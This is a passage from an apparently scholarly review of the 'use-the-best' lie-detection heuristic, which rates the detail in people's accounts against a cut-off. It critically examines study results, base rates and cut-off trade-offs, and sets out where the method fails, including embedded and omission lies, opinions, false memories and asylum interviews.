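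Verschuere and colleagues report that untrained raters separated true statements from false ones better than trained coders did. Both groups assessed 64 statements by students about their movements on campus. The coders went through the statements word by word and counted the details that someone could check. Their counts separated true from false with an effect size (d) of 0.69. The untrained raters, who worked online, gave overall impressions instead, and d was 1.05 for how checkable the statements were and 1.11 for how detailed they were.

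However, the coders' d compares individual statements, whereas the raters' d compares each rater's average rating of eight true statements with their average for eight false ones, and averaging removes much of the variation between statements. Verschuere and colleagues also calculated an average rating for each statement, which allows a fairer comparison. The resulting AUCs were 0.71 and 0.72 for detailedness, and 0.72 and 0.75 for checkability. A d of 0.69 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.69, assuming bell curves with equal spread. The raters' advantage was therefore small, and for detailedness it required averaging the ratings of roughly 10 to 16 people per statement.

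The coders did better than the raters on the interviews about the search for Michelle, with a d of 0.96 against 0.75. This comparison is not quite fair either, because the coders used the whole interview and the raters saw only the first answer.

A more direct test, *When the long road is the shortcut* (2016), favours counting. Fourteen coders counted perceptual and contextual details in one set of 30 statements and rated them on a scale in another set of 30. Counting led to more accurate judgements and closer agreement between coders. When eight of the coders scored 28 statements again a month later, their counts were also more consistent than their ratings. However, the coders felt that rating was quicker. A person judging an account alone is more like one of these coders than like a group of online raters, so counting seems the safer choice when there is a transcript and time to work through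 it. Otherwise, it would help to have two people rate the account independently and average their scores.

### Rating a live interview

Interviewers have no transcript to count details from during an interview. Vrij, Fisher and Leal (2022) consider live counting impossible, and think total detail unsuitable for lie detection partly for this reason. In one of their examples, a speaker explains in a single sentence that they did not see a friend at first because he was waiting at a different entrance. An interviewer would have to tally the seven details in that sentence while following the story. Yet border officers need to decide quickly, and many police interviewers lack the resources to transcribe what suspects say.

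An interviewer could estimate the amount of detail instead of counting it. Vrij and colleagues knew of only two experiments that had compared estimates with counts: the one by Shaw and colleagues, and early work by Verschuere's group, then unpublished. In both, people estimated from written accounts, so Vrij's group thought it premature to assume that interviewers could do the same during a live interview. They suggested that interviewers listen for things they can count, such as complications (discussed in "Checking details instead of counting them").

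The sixth study by Verschuere and colleagues, published the following year, tested live impressions. Four undergraduates interviewed 44 students about their movements on campus. Of the students, 23 had really been looking for somewhere to study, and 21 had stolen an exam paper and were using the search as a cover story. The interviewers did not know who was lying, and they rated the detail of each interview straight after it ended. The cut-off of six gave the right verdict for 79% of the students (see "How accurate a verdict based on detail is").

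The result suggests that interviewers can form a useful impression of detail without counting anything. It only partly answers the objection, because the study was exploratory and had just four interviewers. Their ratings also may not have reflected the amount of detail, since they had met the students and might have given higher scores to those they found convincing for other reasons.

### Long accounts and talkative people

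Length is a poor substitute for detail, although a longer account gives the speaker more room for detail and may seem more complete. In *Honesty repeats itself*, Deeb and colleagues used interviews with 787 people to compare hand counts with the counts of two computer programs, one that counted every word and one that left out repetitions. The values of d below are calculated from the published averages and spreads.

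| What was measured | Truth-tellers | Liars | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details, counted by hand | 95.8 | 58.1 | 0.71 |
| Words, without repetitions | 164.5 | 124.6 | 0.47 |
| All words | 473.2 | 331.0 | 0.37 |

Truth-tellers used 142 more words on average, but word counts varied so much from person to person that they separated the groups less clearly than the hand count did. Some of the extra length was repetition, mostly of function words such as "the" and "and". The practical difference may be small, because all three measures classified accounts with similar accuracy.

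Dividing the number of details by the number of words would stop speakers from scoring higher by rambling. But it would also discard useful evidence, because a liar who gave one detailed sentence would score as well as an honest person who gave ten equally detailed ones.

Talkativeness is harder to correct for. Deeb, Vrij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Veracity Judgments Based on Complications* that two honest people who witness the same event can give very different amounts of detail because one of them talks more. Vrij, Fisher and Leal cite research in which socially skilled people gave more detail and socially anxious people gave less. A fixed cut-off therefore puts a shy honest person at a disadvantage. The interviewer matters as well. *It takes two* describes an experiment in which both the witness and the interviewer could affect the quality of a statement. In it, 45 witnesses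 each saw five events and faced several interviewers, producing 225 interviews in all.

One remedy is to compare speakers with themselves. The interviewer takes a free account, introduces an aid such as a model statement or a sketch, asks for the account again and considers only what is new. Talkative people have less of an advantage because they will already have said a lot the first time. But Vrij and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much new detail to expect from an honest person. After a model statement, the amount of new detail is unlikely to help much, since liars add about as much as truth-tellers do. Vrij, Leal and Fisher therefore advise interviewers to listen for particular kinds of addition, such as new complications.

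## How accurate a verdict based on detail is

In experiments, judges who rate detail and apply a cut-off are usually right about 60% to 70% of the time, and occasionally about 80%. Unguided judges of similar accounts are mostly right between 50% and 60% of the time. It is uncertain how much of this advantage would hold outside the laboratory, partly because many of the best results come from the same 44 interviews with students.

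### How much more detail honest people give

Estimates of the difference in detail between true and false accounts vary widely. *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 meta-analysis by Amado and colleagues, in which total detail was the best of the frequently studied verbal cues, with a Cohen's d of 0.55. The paper's own meta-analysis, of studies in which people described trips, memorable events or mock spy missions, put the figure between 0.28 and 0.45. *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic* (Lob, Chakir and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 0.30 from the 2003 review by DePaulo and colleagues, and one of 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.25) from a 2021 meta-analysis of alibis.

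To see what these figures mean for a judge, suppose that detail scores follow bell curves with the same spread, that half of the speakers are lying, and that the judge puts the cut-off halfway between the two averages. Each average is then d/2 standard deviations from the cut-off. The share of honest accounts above the cut-off is Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) means the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. The same share of lies falls below the cut-off, so:

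**accuracy = Φ(d/2)**

| Estimate | Cohen's d | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DePaulo and colleagues, 2003 | 0.30 | 56% |
| Vrij and colleagues, 2021 | 0.28 to 0.45 | 56% to 59% |
| Amado and colleagues, 2016 | 0.55 | 61% |
| Alibis only, 2021 | 0.94 | 68% |
| For comparison | 1.00 | 69% |

These results assume a judge who measures detail as well as the coders did and knows where to put the cut-off. Someone who measures detail less precisely or misplaces the cut-off would do worse. For the lower estimates, the heuristic would hardly improve on the 54% accuracy of unguided judges.

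Alibis may produce a larger difference because the speaker describes a recent, distinct event with plenty to report. Lob and colleagues add that honest people give more detail when interviewers build rapport and encourage them to continue, as the interviewers in the Dutch experiments did. By contrast, d was only 0.30 in a later test on autobiographical stories (see "How coached liars and language models defeat the heuristic").

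The tendency to publish positive results may also have inflated these estimates. For interview methods designed to make lying harder, Verschuere and colleagues cite a meta-analytic accuracy of 60%, which fell to 55% after a correction for publication bias. Detail may have escaped the worst of the problem. According to Lob and colleagues, it was the one exception in Luke's simulations, and the only cue they knew of with support from independent, preregistered replications. (Preregistration means that researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data.)

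A related cue, the number of clock times a person mentions, did not replicate. In an earlier experiment on a ferry between England and France, honest passengers mentioned more clock times than liars when describing their timetable for the day (d = 0.54). Kleinberg, Warmelink and colleagues (2018), in *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment*, repeated the experiment with 79 passengers on a Dutch ferry. The difference disappeared (d = −0.14), and liars gave more spatial detail than honest passengers. This is weak evidence about alibis, because clock times are only one kind of detail and the passengers were describing plans, not past events. It does suggest caution about any single published effect of this size.

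### The nine studies of 2023

The first seven studies by Verschuere and colleagues mostly compared ratings of true and false accounts. The table gives the difference in ratings as Cohen's d.

| Study | Judges | Accounts | Judges who rated one cue | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 students | 64 handwritten alibis | 0.89 (checkability) | 0.10 (unguided) |
| 2 and 3 | 338 people online | The same 64 alibis | 1.11 (detail), 1.05 (checkability) | 0.06 (unguided) |
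| 4 | 192 people online | 71 interview transcripts | 0.75 (detail) | 0.01 (unguided) |
| 5 | 150 people online | The 64 alibis again | 0.97 and 1.02 (detail) | None |
| 6 | 4 interviewers | 44 live interviews | 1.86 (detail) | None |
| 7 | 171 people, mostly students | 12 videos from Study 6 | 1.73 (detail) | 0.21 (gaze) |

The judges in Study 1 rated how far each statement described activities that a camera had recorded, a payment had documented or an identifiable witness had seen. The study therefore did not test detail itself, although the paper's overview of its results calls the cue "detailedness". The statements were students' accounts of their last 15 minutes on campus. Half of the students were telling the truth, and half had just stolen an exam paper and were posing as ordinary students.

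Studies 2 and 3 added a group who rated detail, and provide the fairest comparison with unguided judgement. Verschuere and colleagues averaged the ratings for each statement, found the cut-off that best separated truths from lies in one study, and applied it to the other. Detail ratings classified 65% and 67% of the statements correctly, and checkability ratings 69% and 70%. Unguided ratings classified only 50% and 52% correctly, although judges could earn a bonus for accuracy.

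The 65% and 67% are based on each statement's average rating, so they are results for small crowds, not individuals. Both studies used the same 64 statements, so the test shows that the cut-off works for new judges but not whether it works for new accounts. The d of 1.11 can't be used in the formula above to predict an individual's accuracy, because it compares averages, not single statements.

Unguided judgement had a combined d of 0.06, but the results varied between studies. Verschuere and colleagues report a d of 0.39 in Study 2 and −0.10 in Study 3. Study 2 did not show a statistically significant advantage for the rated cues over unguided judgement, so they ran it again with about twice as many people and merged the data, which they had not planned to do. Results also varied with the statements judged. Each judge saw one of four sets of 16, and the unguided d ranged from −0.42 to 0.49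 across the sets. For detail it ranged from 0.72 to 1.64, so its lowest value was above the highest for unguided judgement.

The two groups differed less in the cues they said they used. When asked which cue they had relied on most, 44% of those rating detail and 37% of the unguided judges named something related to detail. Perhaps the instruction helps mainly by making people assess detail for every statement and keep other impressions out of the score.

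Another explanation is that the groups had answered different questions. In the referees' reports on the paper, published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one referee thought that rating detail was more like labelling the statements than detecting lies, since those judges never had to say who was lying. Another pointed out that unguided judges might not know any good cues, so outperforming them did not show that using one cue was better than using several. The editors asked for one or two new experiments, which became Studies 8 and 9.

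Study 5 had addressed part of the first objection. Verschuere and colleagues told half of the judges that some statements were false and asked them to find these. They had worried that this would remind people of stereotypes about liars, but the d was 0.97 for these judges and 1.02 for those who were not told about the lies. But both groups gave only detail ratings, so the study did not test whether individuals could turn those ratings into accurate verdicts.

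### One cue, four cues and a cut-off

In Studies 8 and 9, each judge read transcripts of six true and six false statements from the Study 6 interviews and decided whether each was true or false. One group rated only detail before deciding. The other also rated emotion, unexpected complications and either admitting a lack of memory (Study 8) or spontaneous corrections (Study 9). Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025) repeated the comparison with 549 people in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*.

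| What the judges did before deciding | Study 8 | Study 9 | Zickfeld and Elbæk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated detail, no fixed cut-off | 58.9% | – | 62.4% |
| Rated detail, with a cut-off of six | – | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| Rated four cues | 54.3% | 59.1% | 64.2% |

Study 8 was a weak test of whether one cue is better than several, because two of the three extra cues were poor. Trained coders had found no difference between truths and lies in admissions of forgetting (d = 0.00) and hardly any in complications (d = 0.16), yet the instructions described both as signs of truth. According to Verschuere and colleagues, the judges thought that the lies contained more admissions of forgetting, so this cue would have misled anyone who followed the instructions. The study was also small, with 99 judges after exclusions.

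Study 9 had 382 judges and used a better third cue, corrections, which distinguished truths from lies with a d of 0.63. But the groups now differed in another way. Judges who rated only detail had the cut-off of six, while those who rated four cues combined their scores as they saw fit. The seven-point advantage might therefore have come from having a clear rule, from ignoring the other cues, or from both.

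Zickfeld and Elbæk separated these explanations by having two groups rate only detail, one with the cut-off and one without. The group with the cut-off scored 67%, above the four-cue group's 64.2%, so Zickfeld and Elbæk count Study 9 as replicated. The group without the cut-off scored 62.4%, slightly below the four-cue group, so Study 8 did not replicate.

Even the successful replication provides only weak evidence of an advantage. The advantage had a d of 0.20, compared with 0.48 in the original. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none, was 1.23, which is close to no evidence either way. The Bayes factor for Study 8's comparison was 0.06, which favours the absence of an advantage by about 17 to 1.

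The replication therefore gives little support to the idea that people judge better simply because they have fewer cues to consider. It gives more support to the practice of rating detail and applying a fixed cut-off, which was 66% and 67% accurate in two large samples. The four-cue group was 64% accurate, which is also well above what unguided judges usually achieve, so other structured methods may work almost as well.

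Knowing which cues are valid seems to help very little without a procedure for using them. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, asked 246 people about 17 verbal cues and then had them judge true and false stories about bad experiences. Among the participants, 35% thought liars gave less detail, 37% thought they gave more, and most of the rest expected no difference. This is surprising because the correlations described earlier suggest that people tend to trust speakers who give more detail.

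People with more correct beliefs gave slightly higher credibility ratings to true stories. The correlation was 0.136, so beliefs accounted for about 2% of the variation in those ratings. Correct beliefs had no measurable connection with ratings of lies. When people had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", the correlation between correct beliefs and accuracy was not statistically significant, even for truths. Overall, participants recognised 59% of truths and 38% of lies, which is no better than guessing. Bogaard and colleagues suggest that correct beliefs help more with truths because most valid verbal cues are signs of honesty, while lies vary too much to share clear signs.

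### Judges who can see the speaker

A judge who relies on detail alone, on video or in person, has to ignore the speaker's face as well as other features of the account. Concentrating on a single cue is not enough, though, if the cue is a poor sign of lying. In Study 7, Verschuere and colleagues had people watch 12 videos and rate either detail or how much the speaker looked away. The gaze ratings were very accurate, correlating at 0.94 with stopwatch timings, but they barely distinguished truths from lies because honest speakers in these videos looked away 60% of the time and liars 62%.

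Lob and colleagues tested whether a speaker's appearance interferes with judgements of detail. In their first study, 109 people judged 12 statements from the Study 6 interviews, as text or video. Those who rated detail and applied the cut-off of six were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for unguided judges. Video made little difference, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

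Their next two studies used students as judges and made gaze misleading. In one set of eight clips, honest speakers looked away 80% of the time and liars only 29%, the reverse of the stereotype that liars avoid eye contact. In a comparison set, both looked away about 55% of the time. The third study added a group who judged by gaze alone.

| Study and set of clips | Detail, with a cut-off of six | Gaze, with a cut-off of six | Unguided |
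|---|---|---|---|
| Second study, ordinary gaze | 83.5% | – | 57.1% |
| Second study, misleading gaze | 59.5% | – | 56.8% |
| Third study, ordinary gaze | 79.3% | 52.2% | 58% |
| Third study, misleading gaze | 68.0% | 19.0% | 39.4% |

(The 58% follows from the other published averages.) In the second study, misleading gaze removed nearly all of the heuristic's advantage. In the third, judges who used detail lost some accuracy but did far better than unguided judges, who scored well below chance. Lob and colleagues conclude that the heuristic greatly reduces the harm from misleading behaviour but does not eliminate it.

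Gaze may not fully explain the drop, because the sets also differed in detail. In the ordinary set, the original interviewers had rated honest speakers 7.0 for detail on average and liars 3.0. In the misleading set, the averages were 6.5 and 4.5, so the gap was half as wide. Judges who ignored gaze would probably still have found the misleading set harder. Each set had only four truths and four lies, so the results also depend heavily on a few speakers, and the 83.5% in particular may not be typical.

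A judge who reads a transcript cannot be misled by the speaker's gaze, but has to wait for the transcript. A judge who must watch the speaker could at least write down the detail score before considering anything else.

### Judging one person at a time

In most of these experiments, each judge assessed eight to 16 accounts, which gave them a sense of what counted as a lot of detail. A juror or insurance investigator may have only one account to consider. Dando, Sandham and colleagues imitated this situation in *Arabic within culture forensic interviews* (2024) by showing each of 217 native Arabic speakers one of two interviews about a damaged laptop. The researchers had offered both interviewees money to withhold information, but one told the truth anyway. He gave 41 details of the incident, and the liar gave 17.

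About half of the observers rated detail from 1 to 10 and were told to treat a rating of five or below as a sign of lying. They noticed the difference in detail, giving the honest man an average of 7.07 and the liar 5.96. But the liar's average was almost exactly six, the lowest rating that counted as honest, so many observers using the rule judged him truthful even though he had given less than half as much detail as the honest man.

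Dando and colleagues report that the instruction reduced correct identification of the liar from 43% to 23%, but their numbers do not support this. The percentages represent 48 and 26 observers, a total of 74, but only 51 people correctly identified the liar. Seventy-four is the number who judged either man to be lying. Observers with the rule therefore seem to have been less inclined to call anyone a liar. The published totals are not enough to work out how much this affected their accuracy.

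Dando and colleagues suggest that culture may be responsible, since Arabic speakers may regard indirect or less specific answers as normal. Their study had only one liar and one truth-teller, so it cannot separate the effect of culture from the peculiarities of those two people, and they accept that the liar may have had an honest manner. More generally, a cut-off can fail even when observers correctly perceive which account is more detailed, because someone who sees only one account cannot know that 5.96 is low for that kind of interview.

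### What a score below six means

Study 6 by Verschuere and colleagues had the highest accuracy of the nine studies and shows how to interpret a cut-off. The table shows how its four interviewers classified the students.

| | Six or more ("truthful") | Below six ("lying") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest students | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| Lying students | 7 | 14 | 21 |

The interviewers were right about 91% of the honest students and 67% of the liars, and the 79% given earlier is the average of these two rates. A score below six was stronger evidence of lying than a higher score was of honesty, because liars were 7.7 times as likely as honest students to score below six (14/21 divided by 2/23), while honest students were 2.7 times as likely as liars to score six or more.

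Suppose the same rates apply to 1,000 speakers, half of whom are lying. The interviewers would accuse 333 liars and 43 honest people, so 88% of their accusations would be right. If only 100 of the 1,000 are lying, they would accuse 67 liars and 78 honest people, and 46% of their accusations would be right. They would judge 89% of all speakers correctly, slightly fewer than someone who believed everybody. A high score would still be reassuring, since 96% of the people they believed would be honest, compared with 90% of all speakers.

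The sample is far too small to support precise figures. The judges misjudged only two honest students. If they had misjudged three, the share of correct accusations when a tenth of speakers lie would be 36% instead of 46%, and if they had misjudged one, it would be 63%. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 73% to 98% for honest students and from 45% to 83% for liars, and they do not account for there being only four judges.

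There are other reasons to doubt that most judges would do as well. The interviewers were members of the research team, which trained in coding detail for the study. Correspondence published by Nature Human Behaviour shows that the study was an undergraduate thesis project, and that the researchers did not preregister it partly because they did not know how the cut-off would perform. Most importantly, readers who rated detail in transcripts of the same interviews were right only 59% of the time in Study 8. In Study 9, readers had the cut-off but saw just the first 30% of each transcript, and they were right 66% of the time. The gap between readers and interviewers adds to the earlier doubt about whether the interviewers' scores reflected detail alone.

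The next table shows what happens to accusations at lower levels of accuracy, assuming in the second and third rows that judges do equally well on truths and lies.

| Accuracy assumed | Correct accusations if half of speakers lie | Correct accusations if a tenth lie |
|---|---|---|
| Study 6: 91% of truths, 67% of lies | 88% | 46% |
| Study 9: 66% of each | 66% | 18% |
| A d of 0.55: 61% of each | 61% | 15% |

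If a tenth of speakers lie, more than four out of five accusations would be wrong at Study 9's accuracy. A judge could then use low detail as a reason to ask more questions, but not as grounds for an accusation.

Moving the cut-off changes the balance between missed lies and false accusations. The interviewers in Study 6 gave honest students an average of 7.17, with a standard deviation of 1.34, and liars an average of 4.48, with a standard deviation of 1.57. If scores follow bell curves with those averages and spreads, rounded to whole numbers, different cut-offs would have roughly these effects:

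| Score needed for "truthful" | Liars caught | Honest people accused | Correct accusations if a tenth lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 51% | 2% | 71% |
| 6 or more | 74% | 11% | 44% |
| 7 or more | 90% | 31% | 24% |

The right cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. An investigator who only wants to decide which claims deserve a second look might accept a cut-off of seven. Someone whose verdict could get a person fired should prefer five or lower, and accept that many liars will pass.

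Lob and colleagues describe the cut-off of six as an informed guess that splits the scale in half, and it may not suit other speakers, questions or judges. Vrij and colleagues argue that no amount of detail can identify an individual as honest or lying, because the amount depends on the event and on how talkative the person is. The older expert method, Criteria-Based Content Analysis, has the same difficulty. *Proposing immersive virtual reality scenarios for validating verbal content analysis methods* notes that it has no standard cut-off, and that evaluators should compare a statement with what they would expect from that person about that event.

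An organisation that judges many similar accounts could set its own cut-off by scoring past cases in which independent evidence later established the truth. It would need a good number of both truths and lies, all from interviews conducted the same way, and it should test the cut-off on a separate set of cases. The experiments leave out several kinds of lie that such an organisation might meet. These are discussed in "Where the heuristic fails though nobody is trying to beat it".

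## Where the heuristic fails though nobody is trying to beat it

In the experiments that support the heuristic, speakers described something they had done, or claimed to have done, within roughly the last half-hour. Honest speakers remembered it well and had no reason to hold anything back. Liars lied because a researcher told them to, and usually invented the whole activity. Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the heuristic only on memories of events, with honest speakers who were able and willing to give specific details. They suggest that other cues may work better in other situations, and that researchers should test the heuristic on lies people choose to tell and on lies with more at stake.

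Many everyday accounts don't meet these conditions. A liar may change one part of a true story or simply leave something out, and an honest person may remember very little. These speakers can mislead a judge without knowing that the judge is rating detail. (Deliberate countermeasures are the subject of "How coached liars and language models defeat the heuristic".)

### Lies inside a true story

Liars often alter the truth rather than invent a whole story. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, cite two studies in which 67% and 86% of liars based their accounts on something that had happened to them. In their own study, 1,042 people wrote two versions of an event from the past two years. One version was true, and the other contained lies that would bring some advantage, such as a larger insurance payment. The participants then marked the false passages, which made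 up 32% of the words in the average false version.

One writer who had been in a car crash gave a true account of it and a false one. In both versions, the writer collects a dog from its sitter, gets stuck in traffic and meets a driver in his sixties who ignores a stop sign. In the false version, the writer's mother also hurts her leg while shielding the dog. A judge who rates the detail of the whole account will count the sitter, the traffic and the stop sign in favour of the lie.

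When only part of an account is false, the lie reduces the total amount of detail less. Suppose wholly false accounts are less detailed than true ones by a d of 0.96, as in the interviews about the search for Michelle. If only a third of an account is false, and the rest is as detailed as an honest person's, the shortfall should be about a third as large, a d of 0.32. With the cut-off halfway between the averages, accuracy would fall from 68% to 56%.

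Loconte and Kleinberg found even less difference than this. The false versions were slightly longer than the true ones (145 words against 132), possibly because the instructions gave people a reason to add things. Software that measured references to perceptions, people, places and times found no reliable difference overall. Truths about job interviews contained more words about place, movement and time than lies did (d = 0.44), but lies about speeding fines contained more than truths did (d = 0.80). The best of several computer classifiers, a language model trained on these statements, was right 64% of the time.

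The false part of a mixed account may also become more detailed. The interviews about Michelle came from an experiment by Verigin and colleagues (2019), *The interaction of truthful and deceptive information*, in which 144 students described two errands. One was the search for Michelle, and the other was taking photographs of a campus café for a flyer. All the students claimed to have done both, but a quarter had done neither and half had done only one. Verschuere and colleagues used only the students who were honest about both errands or lied about both. The table shows the average number of details for all four groups. (The averages for true descriptions follow from other published figures.)

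| Errand described | Other errand true | Other errand false |
|---|---|---|
| First, true | 36.9 | 34.5 |
| First, false | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Second, true | 35.2 | 34.3 |
| Second, false | 30.1 | 21.6 |

Students who lied about both errands gave about 12 to 14 fewer details per errand than students who were honest about both. When students lied about only one errand, the lie had just one to four fewer details than their true account of the other. This is a problem for police interviewers who start with a neutral topic and use the answer as a baseline for judging later ones.

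Some of these students may have deliberately matched the two descriptions. Those who lied first and then told the truth most often reported matching the amount of detail as their strategy for the second errand. They had also just walked across the campus on a real errand, so they had fresh memories to borrow from. However, the comparison between lies was exploratory, and later evidence is mixed. Loconte and Kleinberg cite an experiment in which lies embedded in true stories were no different in quality from lies in invented ones. Verigin's doctoral thesis, *The Effect of Embedded Lies on the Verbal Quality of Statements*, concludes that liars do aim for consistent quality, but that methods based on verbal cues may still work. Even if they do, a judge who scores the whole account is still judging mostly true detail.

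Judging particular kinds of detail may not solve the problem. In *Cues to deception*, Caso, Cavagnis and colleagues (2023) asked 78 Italian students to describe a memorable day. A third told the truth and mentioned an average of 8.3 complications, a third lied about either the morning or the afternoon and mentioned 6.5, and a third lied about the whole day and mentioned 5.0. The students who lied about half the day did not differ significantly from either other group, though with 26 people in each group the study could easily have missed a real difference. Even the students who were supposed to lie about everything estimated that only 75% of what they said was false.

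### Lies that leave something out

A person can also mislead by leaving out the important part of a true story. For *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies* (2026), Vrij, Leal and colleagues sent 145 people to follow a man through a city. He withdrew cash, collected a package from someone in a shopping centre, took a phone call in a park and gave the package to someone else there.

Afterwards, 42 participants told an interviewer everything they had seen. Another 52 left out the meeting in the park, and 51 left out both meetings and the whole visit to the shopping centre. Vrij and colleagues compared only the parts of the mission that all three groups could describe truthfully.

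Vrij and colleagues found no significant difference between liars and truth-tellers in the number of details about what people perceived, about place and time, or about feelings. They do not report a single total. The liars did give more "common-knowledge details", general statements that need little first-hand experience, such as "And eventually we got to the park". The difference from truth-tellers was d = 1.12 for the smaller omission and d = 1.30 for the larger one.

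Someone who counts every detail would count common-knowledge details in the speaker's favour, even though they are a sign of lying, because a general remark about walking to the park still mentions a movement and a place. But common-knowledge details may not be a dependable cue either. Caso and colleagues found no significant difference in the use of such details between honest students and either group of liars, though those liars were inventing things rather than leaving them out. The passages Vrij and colleagues compared were also short, which may have hidden a difference in other kinds of detail.

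An account that leaves something out tends to be shorter. In an earlier omission experiment that Vrij and colleagues describe, the part that liars had to leave out took up about 20% of the average honest account. A judge who doesn't know what happened can't tell that a fifth of the story is missing, and honest accounts vary in length by much more than that.

### Opinions and plans

Reality monitoring is a theory about memories of events, which include sights, sounds, places and times. An opinion need not include any of these, yet investigators sometimes need to know whether somebody's stated opinions are sincere. For example, Usman Khan, who stabbed two people to death near London Bridge in 2019, had seemed to be a success story for a programme to rehabilitate convicted terrorists.

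Mann, Vrij and colleagues (2023), in *All mouth and trousers?*, argue that counting details makes less sense for opinions than for experiences. They stopped measuring detail because it had not distinguished liars from truth-tellers in their previous experiment on opinions about protest. Their alternative is the Devil's Advocate method, in which the interviewer asks for reasons for and then against the person's stated opinion. Honest people should be better at defending their opinion than attacking it. Liars should show less of a difference, because they believe the reasons against their stated opinion.

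In the new experiment, 110 people read about an injustice and said what kind of protest would be appropriate. Half gave their real opinion, and half claimed to support much milder action than they really did. Coders who did not know who was lying rated the plausibility of the reasons people gave for their stated opinions on a seven-point scale. Honest people averaged 4.4 and liars 3.2 (d = 1.64). The honest answers were also clearer and more personal. However, honest people also sounded more plausible when arguing against their opinion, so the comparison between arguments for and against did not work as intended.

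Counting arguments instead of details does not seem reliable. In one experiment, honest people gave an average of 3.0 supporting arguments across three questions, and liars gave 1.0. But one earlier experiment found no significant difference, and another found that liars gave more arguments.

Plans are difficult for a similar reason. Someone describing what they will do this afternoon has not yet seen or heard any of it, so honest people and liars both have to imagine it. Kleinberg and colleagues asked passengers on the Dutch ferry about their timetable and their route from the harbour. Across the two answers, liars gave 9.7 spatial details per 100 words and honest passengers gave 7.5. About 82% of the passengers had made the crossing before, so most of the liars could describe roads and villages they already knew. An honest passenger with a simple plan may have little to say. One passenger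 said little about the route beyond taking the car to Elst.

### Honest people with little to say

Caso and colleagues warn that plenty of detail can be a sign of honesty, but a lack of it does not in itself imply lying. In the live interviews that Verschuere and colleagues conducted, a score below six was stronger evidence than a higher one, but that result depended on honest students almost always giving detailed accounts of something they had just done.

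Suppose honest people have forgotten more, so their scores fall while liars' scores stay the same. The table starts with the averages and spreads from those interviews and again assumes bell curves, with scores rounded to whole numbers.

| Average score of honest people | Honest people who score below six | How many times likelier a liar is to score below six |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2, as in the interviews | 11% | 7.0 |
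| 6.2 | 31% | 2.4 |
| 5.2 | 60% | 1.2 |

A fall of two points in truthful people's scores would make a low score almost worthless as evidence. Liars' scores might well stay the same, because someone who makes up a story today doesn't need to remember what happened two years ago.

Besides forgetting, honest people may leave details out because they are embarrassed, want to protect someone else or distrust the interviewer. Distress can also affect the memory itself. Drouin, Ross and Cornelius note in *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (2025) that real memories of childhood sexual abuse may come back as flashes that are not tied to a particular time or place. A coder counting details of time and place would give such an account a low score. When a speaker needs an interpreter, an interpreter who summarises may leave out the details the judge is looking for.

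### Detailed memories of events that never happened

An honest speaker can also give a detailed account of something that never happened. Researchers have studied this by planting false memories. In the best-known method, described by Drouin and colleagues, a relative supplies true stories from the participant's childhood. The researchers add a false one about getting lost in a shopping centre at about age five, then ask the participant to remember all the events. About 25% of the 24 participants in the original 1995 study came to accept the false event as a memory, as did 35% in a 2023 replication.

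The false story contains real details. An example in *Unringing the bell* (2024) names the participant's mother, brother and other companions, and is set in a toy shop where the child runs ahead to look at the Lego. The researchers based such stories on what relatives had told them about the family's usual shopping trips. A participant who adds more real memories of those trips could give a detailed false account without intending to deceive anyone.

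How many people form false memories depends on what researchers count as a memory. A review of experiments on such memories, *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, found that stricter definitions reduced the average from 47% of participants to 15%. Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that 70% of students in one experiment who heard a false story about committing a crime as a teenager came to remember it. Other researchers reanalysed the interviews and put the figure at 26% to 30%, because many of the students seemed to believe the story without remembering the event.

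False memories tended to be less detailed than real ones in an experiment with 77 students that Drouin and colleagues describe. Detail may therefore help tell them apart on average, but observers find it hard to recognise the richest false memories. In *Do False Memories Look Real?* (Shaw, 2020), each student watched videos of one person from the crime experiment describing a real memory and a false one, and judged after each video whether the event had happened.

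| Observers | False memories correctly identified | True memories correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 124 people | 57% | 61% |
| Second study, all 82 people | 44% | 63% |
| Second study, the 28 who heard only the sound | 32% | 61% |

Observers in Shaw's study were no better than chance at identifying the false memories. Those who could only listen did worst, but the differences between sound, silent video and full video were not statistically significant. The observers used their own methods, so the study did not test the heuristic. Shaw also chose true and false accounts of similar length, which may have made them more alike in detail than usual.

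A judge who decides that one of these speakers is honest would be right, because the speaker believes the story, but would be wrong to conclude that the event happened.

### Asylum interviews

Asylum interviews can combine several of these problems. Applicants often have no documents or witnesses, so the decision may depend on whether an official believes their account. The events may have happened years ago, and many applicants speak through an interpreter.

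The UK Home Office's guidance for its caseworkers, *Assessing Credibility and Refugee Status* (2015), treats level of detail as one sign of credibility, on the grounds that people who have lived through an event will describe it more expressively than people who have not, and will mention what they saw, heard, felt or thought. Reality monitoring predicts much the same. Under the guidance, caseworkers should also consider why an honest applicant might say little, including trauma, shame and mistrust of officials. In *Beyond Proof* (2013), the UN refugee agency also accepts sufficient detail as an indicator of credibility, but says that officials must allow for the applicant's circumstances.

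Research on refugees suggests these allowances matter. Graham, Herlihy and Brewin (2014), in *Overgeneral Memory in Asylum Seekers and Refugees*, asked people to recall specific events. Those with post-traumatic stress disorder and depression recalled fewer specific memories than those with neither. The people most harmed by persecution may therefore be among the least able to give the kind of account that the guidance associates with real experience.

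Some asylum applicants remember what happened but cannot bring themselves to describe it. Bögner, Herlihy and Brewin (2007) interviewed 27 refugees and asylum seekers for *Impact of Sexual Violence on Disclosure During Home Office Interviews*. Those who had experienced sexual violence reported more shame, and more difficulty disclosing personal information to officials, than those who had experienced other kinds of violence.

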